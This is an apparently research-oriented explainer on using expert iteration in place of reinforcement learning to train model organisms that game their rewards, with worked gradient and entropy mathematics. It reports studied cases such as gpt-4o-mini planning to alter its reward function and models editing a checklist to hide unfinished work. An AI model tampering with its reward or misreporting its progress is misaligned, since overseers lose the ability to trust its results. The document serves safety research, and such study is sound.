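# Expert iteration as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning in misalignment experiments

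## How models are trained to cheat for research, and what expert iteration saves

Reinforcement learning trains a large language model in a loop. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a second model gives each answer a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training to teach models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write working code. The reward is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes raise it without doing the task properly.

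Some of these cheats are small, like telling users what they want to hear, but others, like rewriting the code that computes the reward, would be serious in a system that people rely on. Researchers therefore ask whether small cheats lead to larger ones, for example whether a model rewarded for flattery will later falsify a record, even though it was never rewarded for that. They deliberately train a model to cheat and then test it on tasks that were not in its training. Many such experiments replace full reinforcement learning with expert iteration, in which researchers sample answers from the model, fine-tune it on (train it further on) the high-reward ones, and repeat. Expert iteration is simpler and usually cheaper, but it is an open question whether it spreads cheating in the same way.

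### Gaming, tampering and model organisms

Researchers call this kind of cheating specification gaming, or gaming for short. It means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Many papers use the term "reward hacking" instead. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting rewards at checkpoints and never finished the race.

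Reward tampering is gaming in which the model alters the code or record that determines its reward. In one test by McKee-Reid and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, located the function that calculated its reward and wrote that it would change the return value to get a higher score. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on successful cheats in easier tasks. This made it a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a form of misalignment so that they can study it.

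The basic measurement in these experiments is the gaming rate, the share of samples in which a model games a task. A high gaming rate on the training tasks only confirms that the training worked. The research question is how much the model games tasks it did not train on, which is called held-out gaming. Some experiments also test for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow task. A model can show a lot of held-out gaming without emergent misalignment.

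### Expert iteration step by step

Expert iteration began in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite edges of the board. A tree search, the "expert", simulated thousands of continuations before choosing a move, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learned to imitate its choices without searching. The apprentice then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated.

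Language-model researchers kept the cycle and mostly dropped the tree search. In their version the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose M prompts. In gaming research these are usually tasks with a known loophole.
2. Sample N answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
3. Score all M × N answers with the reward function.
4. Filter the answers. A threshold filter keeps every answer above a set reward, while a best-of-N filter keeps the top-scoring answer to each prompt.
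5. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers by ordinary supervised learning, which makes those answers more likely.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, or stop.

A filtered round is one pass of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. The method is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or RAFT ("reward ranked fine-tuning"). Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *RAFT* as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

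Two experiments that both report "expert iteration" may have trained on quite different mixtures of answers, depending on how they filtered them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Best-of-N keeps the best answer to each prompt, even though the best answer to the fifth scores a mediocre 0.6. Taking the five best answers overall drops the fifth prompt and keeps two answers to the third, as would a threshold of 0.7. If the reward is 1 for gaming and 0 for an honest attempt, and none of the N samples for a prompt games, best-of-N still passes an honest answer on to fine-tuning, while a threshold filter passes nothing. When gaming is rare, best-of-N therefore dilutes the training set with honest answers, whereas a threshold shrinks it.

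Dropping the tree search also had a drawback. Anthony and colleagues valued search because it could find strong lines of play far from anything the apprentice would have tried. In the language-model version, the expert is just the model's own best answers, which Dong and colleagues describe as the model learning from its own best-of-K policy. Filtering therefore can't select a cheat that the model never samples.

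### PPO and GRPO in the same form

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, so a policy with low entropy gives much the same answer every time. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current model. Samples from an older version are called stale, and samples from another source are called off-policy.

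Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, was the standard algorithm for training chat models when most of the methods in this field took shape. It works like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample an answer to each from the current policy, typically one per prompt.
2. Score each answer and subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting point.
3. Compute an advantage for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.
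4. Make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size, and clip the change.
5. Update the critic, the network that supplied the expectations behind the advantages.
6. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The advantage is how much better or worse a sample scored than expected for its prompt. In PPO, the expected score comes from the critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each point in the answer. If an answer scores 0.6 when the critic predicted 0.8, its advantage is negative, even though 0.6 might be a good score on a harder prompt.

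Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. With a clip setting of 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20 percent more likely, and a token with negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less likely. This lets the trainer take several small steps on one batch (Lambert says one to four is common) without moving the policy too far toward a few lucky samples.

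To compute the KL penalty, the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and checks how much more probable each answer has become than it was under that copy. The penalty grows as the policy drifts further from the reference model. One purpose of the penalty is to discourage gaming of the reward, so it is awkward to use in an experiment meant to produce gaming. Dong and colleagues list it as an optional addition to their method.

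Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a later variant that does without the critic:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every answer.
3. Compute each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.
4. Update the policy with clipping, as in PPO. Any KL penalty enters here, as a separate term in the update.
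5. Discard the groups and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In a group of eight answers to a task with a loophole, two might exploit it and earn 1, while six are honest and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so GRPO gives each gaming answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each honest answer about −0.6. GRPO trains on all eight answers and makes the six honest ones, the negative samples, less likely. Expert iteration with a threshold filter would discard those six and train only on the two gaming answers. Negative samples in a gaming experiment are mostly honest attempts, so PPO and GRPO train the model away from honesty as well as towards the cheat. Expert iteration lowers the probability of honest answers only indirectly, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

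### Whose answers the model trains on

Fine-tuning on kept samples is easy to confuse with fine-tuning on demonstrations because the training step is identical. They differ in whether the model being trained wrote the answers. School of Reward Hacks, the dataset in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, consists of 1,073 short dialogues in which a user sets a task, names the metric for judging it, and receives a poor answer that scores well on the metric. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies such as lies or dangerous advice. A model trained on this dataset imitates GPT-4o's examples of gaming a metric, without exploring or receiving any reward.

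Demonstrations can teach a model a cheat that it would never have sampled itself. But they are off-policy, and the model also picks up other distinctive features of their writer's style. These experiments show the effects of learning to cheat by imitation, which may differ from the effects of discovering cheats under reward.

Some real pipelines combine expert iteration with imitation of a stronger model. In *Llama 2*, the report on a family of open models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) ran rejection sampling only on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning that model on its own selected answers was expert iteration. They then fine-tuned the smaller models on the large model's selected answers, which was imitation.

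### Breadth against depth in Llama 2

The Llama 2 team used both expert iteration and PPO on its largest model. Touvron and colleagues (2023) describe the difference between the two methods as one of breadth and depth. Expert iteration is broader because it draws K answers to each prompt, while PPO draws one. PPO is deeper because each sample comes from a policy that was updated in the previous step, whereas a round of expert iteration takes all its samples from the policy it started with.

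Sampling many answers per prompt helps because the best one scores higher than a typical one. When the team plotted rewards for up to 100 samples per prompt, the maximum kept rising while the median stayed flat, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. The gap depends on how varied the answers are. After training, the best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) for 10 to 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3, and the team had to readjust it as the model changed. A plausible explanation is that training had lowered the model's entropy, so it needed more added randomness to produce usefully different answers.

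Touvron and colleagues note that the contrast between rejection sampling and PPO fades when filtered rounds repeat, since each round starts from an updated model. The difference remains large, though. Llama 2-Chat went through five versions, and the team used only rejection sampling until the fourth, whereas a single PPO run updated the policy over 200 to 400 iterations, with a batch size of 512. This could matter a good deal for gaming, because a cheat that turns up early in a PPO run makes the next batch more likely to cheat, while one that turns up early in a filtered round has no effect on the remaining samples.

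The team also found that training their third version only on samples from the second made it worse at some things, including writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem. Using samples from older versions of the model did no evident harm in this case.

### What the simpler method saves

The early papers stressed that expert iteration saves memory. Dong and colleagues point out that it can load one model at a time. The policy generates samples and is unloaded, the reward model scores them and is unloaded, and then the policy is fine-tuned. PPO normally holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. In *OpenRLHF*, which presents an open-source training framework, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model that used 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Only four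 held the model being trained, while eight held the other three models and four generated the samples.

In 2026, choosing expert iteration over a stripped-down GRPO run saves much less memory than the 2023 comparison suggests. GRPO has no critic. Lambert observes that many reasoning set-ups now turn off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model, and gaming experiments often compute the reward with a short script instead of a reward model. That leaves only the policy and a copy of it for sampling.

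Software that generates text quickly is usually separate from software that trains, so researchers have to copy the updated weights from one to the other. Expert iteration needs this once per filtered round, and saving a file is enough, while PPO and GRPO need it after every batch or every few batches. The transfer is quick, and the burden is mostly engineering. Hu and colleagues measured a transfer time of about 4 seconds out of 471 for a 7-billion-parameter model working through 1,024 prompts, and about 112 out of 4,489 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Touvron and colleagues found that generation on their largest models slowed by a factor of about 20 until they gathered the weights on each machine before sampling. According to Lambert, many reinforcement-learning systems now generate samples with slightly outdated weights, because strict on-policy training leaves expensive hardware idle.

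Needing less tuning may be the advantage that matters most to a small team. Dong and colleagues list four settings for their method: batch size, the share of samples to keep, temperature, and the optional KL coefficient. The list omits the learning rate, which any fine-tuning run also needs. Hu and colleagues list eleven tricks for keeping PPO stable, including separate learning rates for policy and critic and a warm-up period in which only the critic learns. Supervised training at scale needs tuning too, though. For Olmo 3, a fully open model for which Lambert quotes compute figures, the developers tried four learning rates in the supervised stage, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. The first reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The developers then continued their best run for another 21 days on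 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours.

Gaming experiments are far smaller than that, and many involve no tuning. McKee-Reid and colleagues used default settings throughout because of the cost of searching for better ones. That is understandable, but it weakens any negative result. If a model fails to carry its gaming over to a new task after one untuned round, the cause may be the method or just a poorly chosen learning rate.

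Access to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, was for some time a strong practical reason to choose expert iteration. A filtered round requires only a service that takes a file of examples and returns a fine-tuned model. PPO and GRPO need token probabilities and control over the update itself, which such a service does not offer. McKee-Reid and colleagues used expert iteration to train gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but replaced one task on political flattery with a philosophical one to comply with the usage policy.

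OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations new to the platform, and in July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to the software company Tessl, remaining customers have until January 2027 to run their last jobs, while Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models to enterprise customers. For open-weight models, reinforcement learning is becoming easier to run. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service that runs supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on models such as Qwen and GLM. The customer writes the training loop and the company operates the machines. This removes much of the engineering work that made expert iteration an attractive alternative, but researchers still have to tune the reinforcement learning.

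### When the saving disappears

These savings all apply to training, but sampling often takes longer. When Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, generating the answers took about 80 percent of the total time. Expert iteration also has to generate answers, and it discards most of them.

The number of samples that expert iteration throws away depends on the gaming rate. If a model games a task with probability p, a researcher must draw 1/p samples on average to get one gaming example. McKee-Reid and colleagues stopped training if a task yielded fewer than ten examples to keep. Collecting ten takes 20 samples on average when half of the answers game the task, and 10,000 when one in a thousand does.

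| Gaming rate p | Average samples for ten gaming examples | Share of GRPO groups of eight that contain both gaming and honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

These are averages, and chance matters when the expected number of examples is small. A researcher who draws exactly 10,000 samples at p = 0.001 will get fewer than ten examples about 46 percent of the time.

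McKee-Reid and colleagues tested models on a task where a model could score well only by editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. Without any training or feedback, GPT-4o gamed the task 0.2 percent of the time, so collecting ten examples would take about 5,000 samples. They found no gaming by gpt-4o-mini in 10,000 trials, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate below about 0.03 percent. Ten examples would then take more than 33,000 samples, and possibly far more.

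Reinforcement learning needs as many samples as expert iteration to find the first gaming answer. At p = 0.001, fewer than one GRPO group in a hundred contains one (right-hand column of the table). In all the other groups, every answer earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. After the first success, reinforcement learning needs fewer samples, because each success in PPO or GRPO makes the next one likelier. Expert iteration keeps the policy fixed within a filtered round, so the tenth example takes as many samples as the first. If every success doubled the gaming rate, ten successes would take about 2,000 samples instead of 10,000. Real updates usually raise the rate by less, but they still reduce the number of samples needed. In long agent tasks, where one sample can run to many pages of commands and output, the extra samples expert iteration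 needs may well cost more than its simpler training saves.

A researcher can recover part of the difference by running many small filtered rounds and fine-tuning after every few cheats the model finds. This makes expert iteration more like on-policy reinforcement learning without the negative samples, but somewhat less convenient. Researchers more often raise p before training starts, by picking tasks the model already games often, working up to hard cheats through easier ones (as in the reward-tampering curriculum), or letting the model see its score and try again. Each of these makes the experiment practical but also changes what it tests, since the model no longer has to find a rare cheat unaided.

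The 1/p figure also assumes that only gaming answers pass the filter. That held for McKee-Reid and colleagues because their tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward. They acknowledge that in realistic training, gaming would probably make up a small fraction of the kept samples. If a model solves a coding task honestly 40 percent of the time and games it 1 percent of the time, and both earn full marks, a threshold filter keeps forty honest solutions for every gamed one.

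## What the mathematics says about the two updates

When the reward is either 0 or 1, a small enough step on fresh samples changes the model in the same direction under expert iteration and reinforcement learning, at least for a single prompt. This is true even though expert iteration discards most of its samples and reinforcement learning trains on all of them. Differences arise because the methods weight prompts differently, use a limited number of samples, and may take many training steps on the same ones.

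In a small example, a model faces a task with a loophole. It answers honestly with probability 0.90, uses cheat A with probability 0.08 and cheat B with probability 0.02, so the gaming rate p is 0.10. Both cheats earn a reward of 1 and honest answers earn 0.

### The policy gradient for a 0/1 reward

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) for the reward. The gaming rate is the total probability of the rewarded answers:

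p = Σ r(y) π(y)

Reinforcement learning raises p by following its gradient, ∇p, which lists how fast p changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so ∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). That sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. But calculus gives the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting it turns the sum into an average that a trainer can estimate by sampling:

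∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over the model's own answers

The term ∇log π(y) is also the direction of an ordinary fine-tuning step on answer y. Davis and Recht (2025) use this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* to argue that reinforcement learning on language models mostly looks like supervised learning on outputs the model generates. REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, follows this estimate directly by taking a fine-tuning step on each rewarded answer and ignoring the rest.

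To put numbers on the example, give each behaviour its own logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Raising one logit raises that behaviour's probability at the expense of the others. A fine-tuning step on one sample raises the logit of the sampled behaviour in proportion to 1 − π and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own π. Averaging over the two cheats gives ∇p:

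- honest: −0.09
- cheat A: +0.072
- cheat B: +0.018

### The gradient over kept samples

Expert iteration with a threshold filter keeps only the rewarded answers. Among those, answer y makes up a share r(y)π(y)/p. The average fine-tuning gradient over the kept samples is therefore

Σ [r(y) π(y) / p] ∇log π(y) = ∇p / p = ∇log p

This is the policy gradient divided by the gaming rate. In the example, the kept samples are 80 percent A and 20 percent B, and the gradient for each logit is that behaviour's share of the kept samples minus its current probability. This gives 0 − 0.90 = −0.90 for honesty, 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 for A, and 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 for B, which are ten times the reinforcement-learning numbers. Expert iteration never trains on an honest answer, but on average it lowers the honest logit as much, relative to the others, as reinforcement learning does.

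In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves the same identity and notes that a trainer can absorb the factor 1/p into the learning rate. If a researcher resamples after every update, expert iteration becomes REINFORCE.

The identity holds for all of a network's parameters, not just for three logits. If two small updates move the parameters in the same direction, they have the same effects on other tasks, apart from their size. One small step of expert iteration on fresh samples should therefore spread cheating to held-out tasks as one small step of REINFORCE would, apart from the size of the step. Any difference in generalization must come from something this calculation leaves out.

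### How the filter weights hard prompts

Real experiments use many prompts, and the factor 1/p differs between them. Suppose a model games one task half the time and another 1 percent of the time. In REINFORCE, the first task supplies fifty rewarded samples for every one from the second. Expert iteration weights the tasks the same way if the researcher pools all the kept samples into one training set, because the average gradient over the pool is the gradient of the average gaming rate, multiplied by a constant.

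Keeping one gaming sample per prompt gives the two tasks equal numbers of examples, which multiplies the hard task's relative influence by fifty. With a limited number of samples the boost is smaller, because the hard task often yields no cheat to keep. The chance of at least one cheat in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected gradient is ∇p times (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that averaging over each prompt's kept samples gives the same weight. More samples per prompt therefore change what the method optimizes as well as reducing the noise, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise.

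GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies ∇p by about 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large. Applying Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups shows that most of this effect disappears when groups are small. The table gives the weight on the hard task (p = 0.01) relative to the easy one (p = 0.5).

| Method | Unlimited samples per prompt | Eight samples per prompt |
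|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or expert iteration on pooled samples | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 5 | 1.4 |
| Expert iteration, one gaming sample per prompt | 50 | 3.9 |

GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1, so a task that the model games 99 percent of the time gets the same weight as one it games 1 percent of the time. In expert iteration, the weight falls steadily as gaming becomes more common.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting over another, because a model that earns the reward on every prompt maximizes all of them. The choice matters more in a gaming experiment that stops early. If the rare cheats are also serious, a run that keeps one gaming sample per prompt gives them more weight in training than a pooled or GRPO run would.

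As the previous section described, a best-of-N filter dilutes the training set if it keeps an honest answer when it finds no cheat. For the hard task with N = 8, about 92 percent of the kept answers are honest. These answers barely affect the first step, cutting the weight on ∇p from 7.7 to 6.8, because fine-tuning a model that is already 99 percent honest on another honest answer changes it very little. They matter much more if fine-tuning continues until the model matches its training set, because the gaming rate in that round then can't exceed the share of gaming answers in the set, which is 7.7 percent.

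### What negative samples add

PPO and GRPO subtract a baseline, the expected reward, before they weight each sample. This turns honest answers into negative samples, but it does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero:

average of ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the expected update, because it only subtracts b times this average, which is zero. In the example the natural baseline is 0.1, so each cheat has an advantage of +0.9 and each honest answer −0.1. The table shows how one sample of each kind changes the logits with a step size of one.

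| Sample | Probability | Advantage | Honest logit | A logit | B logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | −0.1 | −0.010 | +0.008 | +0.002 |
| Cheat A | 0.08 | +0.9 | −0.810 | +0.828 | −0.018 |
| Cheat B | 0.02 | +0.9 | −0.810 | −0.072 | +0.882 |
| Weighted average | | | −0.090 | +0.072 | +0.018 |

The bottom row matches the gradient without a baseline. GRPO uses the group average as a baseline, and that average includes each sample's own reward. On its own, including it multiplies the expected gradient by 7/8 in groups of eight and leaves its direction unchanged.

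Although the averages agree, individual samples have different effects. In reinforcement learning, an honest sample raises the logit of B by 0.002 even though B did not appear, while a sample of A lowers it by 0.018. Suppose a batch contains 45 honest answers, five uses of A and no B. The honest answers raise B's logit by 45 × 0.002 = 0.09 and the uses of A lower it by 5 × 0.018 = 0.09, so the logit does not change. This is true of any batch without B when the baseline is the batch's own average reward, because the advantages then sum to zero. Expert iteration trains only on the five uses of A, each of which lowers B's logit.

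This makes little difference to B's probability in the first step, because that probability also depends on the other logits. The honest logit is falling fast, so B's probability rises under both methods, by about 7.4 percent per unit of step size with negative samples and 7.2 percent without them (after adjusting for the factor 1/p). The gap becomes important only when fine-tuning continues on the same five samples.

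Baselines also reduce noise. In the example, subtracting 0.1 cuts the total variance of the three logit updates by about a fifth. If the model already gamed the task 90 percent of the time, and still chose A four times as often as B, subtracting the new baseline of 0.9 would cut the variance by about two thirds. Without a baseline in that case, each sample of A would lower B's logit by the full amount and each sample of B would do the same to A's, even though A and B earn the same reward. Tajwar and colleagues note that no theorem guarantees a reduction for their own estimator, but they found that subtracting a baseline usually helped, particularly with few samples per prompt.

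Once a model games a task every time, every advantage is zero and reinforcement learning with an accurate baseline stops changing the policy. Expert iteration keeps changing it, because every sample passes the filter and the model trains on a random draw of its own answers. The balance between cheats A and B therefore drifts by chance. If a researcher trained to convergence on each draw, one cheat would eventually disappear, and A would survive four times in five. A researcher can prevent this by ending the rounds once the gaming rate stops rising.

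### Many steps on the same samples

Trainers usually take more than one step on each batch. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current model, and the two methods handle this differently.

Reinforcement learning multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance ratio, which is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. This keeps the expected gradient correct for the current policy. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that these ratios can grow very large as the policy changes, so that a few samples dominate the update. If the probability of A rose from 0.08 to 0.80, each old sample of A would count ten times. PPO clips the ratios to limit this effect.

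Expert iteration filters the samples before training starts, then weights every kept sample equally throughout the round, without using a ratio. Russo describes the later steps as supervised steps towards a fixed target, the original policy restricted to its successes. In the example, with unlimited samples, that target is 80 percent A and 20 percent B. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each cheat until it matches that cheat's share of the kept samples, so A is still four times as likely as B at the end.

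Repeated gradient ascent on fresh samples has no such stopping point. The gradient on each cheat's logit is proportional to the cheat's current probability, so A gains faster than B and A's lead keeps growing. The table shows the result if the steps are tiny and the samples unlimited. The second, third and fourth rows apply to both REINFORCE and expert iteration that resamples after every step, because ∇p and ∇log p always point in the same direction. Entropy is in natural-log units.

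| | Honest | A | B | A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 to 1 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent to p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.046 | 10 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent to p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.868 | 0.032 | 27 to 1 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent to p = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.979 | 0.011 | 88 to 1 | 0.12 |
| One filtered round to convergence, unlimited samples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 0.50 |
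| One filtered round to convergence, B missed | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last row shows the danger of a small sample. In 50 samples a researcher expects five cheats, four of them A and one B, but there is a 36 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that B never appears. Fine-tuning to convergence on the remaining samples then removes B. Its probability rises at first as honest answers become less likely, but starts to fall once the probability of an honest answer is down to about half. Later rounds can't recover B because the model no longer produces it. Getting the chance of missing B below 1 percent takes about 230 samples.

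PPO limits the damage that one unlucky batch can do. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every probability stays within 20 percent of its old value, entropy also changes by at most 20 percent. In the example, one batch could then move entropy from 0.38 to between 0.30 and 0.45, whereas a full filtered round can take it to zero. In practice the guarantee is looser. Clipping stops a sample from pushing its own probability any further, but other samples can still move that probability through shared parameters. Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits biases the measured ratios upwards. Answers that are gaining probability then reach the clipping limit too early, which holds back rare answers.

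Expert iteration can therefore leave a model with either more or less variety in its cheating than reinforcement learning would. Training to convergence on many samples preserves the original mix of cheats, but doing so on few samples can eliminate the rare ones. If a researcher takes only a step or two per round, the result is close to REINFORCE. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless a paper reports the number of kept samples and training steps.

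### Forward KL and the mix of cheats

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Let q be the filtered target, with 0.80 on A and 0.20 on B. The forward KL divergence from q to the policy π is

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/π(y)]

Fine-tuning on kept samples minimizes −Σ q(y) log π(y), which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant. The divergence is zero when the policy matches q. It rises to 0.43 for a policy with 99 percent A and 1 percent B, and becomes infinite if B disappears, because the policy then assigns zero probability to an answer that q includes. Expected reward is 1 in all three cases, so the reward term in reinforcement learning does not favor any of the three policies.

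*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why reinforcement learning makes models less varied. The paper shows that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(π‖q′), where q′ is a softened version of the filtered target that still gives some probability to unrewarded answers. As the penalty shrinks, q′ approaches q. Reverse KL penalizes a policy much more for giving answers the target rules out than for omitting answers the target includes. A policy that uses only A has a reverse KL of just 0.22 relative to q.

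Both divergences have the same minimum if the policy can represent the target exactly, and q′ also keeps A and B at 4 to 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could therefore preserve the mix in principle if it ran for long enough. The two updates differ when training stops early or the model can't fit the target, which is the usual situation for a real network. Kruszewski and colleagues note that nothing protects diversity without a KL penalty. Gaming experiments often don't use one.

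When the target comes from a finite sample, forward KL penalises the model only for losing behaviours that appear in that sample. If none of the 50 samples contained B, then q puts no probability on B, and the fine-tuning loss does not penalise the model for losing it.

### Positive samples, negative samples and entropy

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell quickly when they trained a model on positive samples alone, but stayed close to the original model's level when they trained it on negative samples alone. This supports only the first half of a common claim in this literature, that positive samples reduce entropy and negative samples increase it. They explained that rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including good ones, while penalizing it redistributes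 probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities.

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that with 0/1 rewards, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it. But the proof assigns the same positive advantage to every action, as if the model earned a reward whatever it did. The result does not hold when the rewarded behaviour is rare. In the three-behaviour example, training only on the two cheats raises entropy at first, because it moves probability away from the dominant honest answer.

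Petrenko and colleagues give a more reliable rule. Rewarding an answer that is already likely lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one generally raises it, while penalties do the opposite. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in entropy into two terms. One depends on the sampled answer and changes sign when that answer's probability equals e^(−H), where H is the entropy. The other is the same whichever answer the model gives, and is never negative for a rewarded sample. In the example, e^(−H) is 0.69 and both cheats have lower probabilities than that, so they count as rare and rewarding either one raises entropy.

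For a 0/1 reward, the expected updates from positive and negative samples point in the same direction. The average of ∇log π over all answers is zero, so the rewarded and unrewarded parts of that average sum to zero. Training reverses the sign of the unrewarded part, so both parts then point along ∇p, where p is the probability of a rewarded answer. With a baseline of 0.1, positive samples supply 90 percent of the expected gradient and negative samples supply 10 percent. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues minimize are −p and 1 − p, averaged over prompts, which differ only by a constant.

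The observed contrast must therefore come from practical details of training, such as limited samples and several updates per batch. The drift described above is a likely cause. Positive-only training keeps reinforcing whatever the model happened to sample, even after it has solved a problem, while negative-only training stops when there are no failures left to penalize. Expert iteration is positive-only training, so it can drift in the same way.

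Negative samples don't always preserve variety either. Early in a gaming experiment, the dominant behaviour is honesty, and penalizing it spreads probability across the alternatives. *e3* (2025), a paper on training models to explore, proves that negative gradients raise entropy when the most likely action is not the rewarded one, under some conditions on how the remaining probability is spread. Without negative gradients, a batch with no success usually leaves entropy unchanged. But the probability spreads unevenly. In the example, 86 percent of the probability taken from one penalized honest answer goes to A and only 14 percent to B, although B started with a fifth of the cheating probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that probability taken from a penalized answer goes mainly to the other dominant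 answers.

Later in training, the effect on B reverses. Once A has reached 0.868 and B is at 0.032, penalizing one of the few remaining honest answers moves probability from both honesty and B to A. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how repeated negative gradients concentrate probability on outputs that are already dominant. Adding negative samples to expert iteration would give some help in preserving rare cheats at the start of training and probably none near the end.

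### When the reward separates behaviours poorly

So far each behaviour has earned a reward either always or never. Many real cheats work only some of the time, and honest attempts often succeed too. With unlimited samples, a filtered round trained to convergence multiplies each behaviour's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. If a cheat passes 60 percent of the time and an honest attempt passes 40 percent of the time, a model that starts with 10 percent cheating ends the round with 14 percent. It takes about eleven such rounds to reach 90 percent.

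Russo proves that with exact data a filtered round never reduces the success rate, and that the relative improvement depends on how much success rates vary between the actions the model already takes. When they vary little, a round hardly changes the policy. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and one round closes only 1 percent of the gap to always choosing the better one. Longer fine-tuning on the same filtered data doesn't help, because even a perfect fit to the data gives only this small improvement. One or two rounds on a task where honest work also scores well should therefore produce little gaming, on the training task or elsewhere. A null result there would be weak evidence about what a long reinforcement-learning run would do.

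The two updates also differ when rewards are graded. A threshold filter turns each score into a pass or a fail, so it optimizes the chance of passing, while reinforcement learning optimizes the average score. A moderately high threshold can speed up learning if good behaviours reliably clear it. Russo simulated one option with a steady average of 0.9 alongside 99 volatile options that averaged 0.5. Moderate to high thresholds favoured the steady option, but very high ones selected volatile options that occasionally scored near the maximum, and average performance fell. Similarly, an extreme threshold in a gaming experiment could favour a cheat that sometimes gets full marks over one that reliably gets most of them.

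### Behaviours that the model never samples

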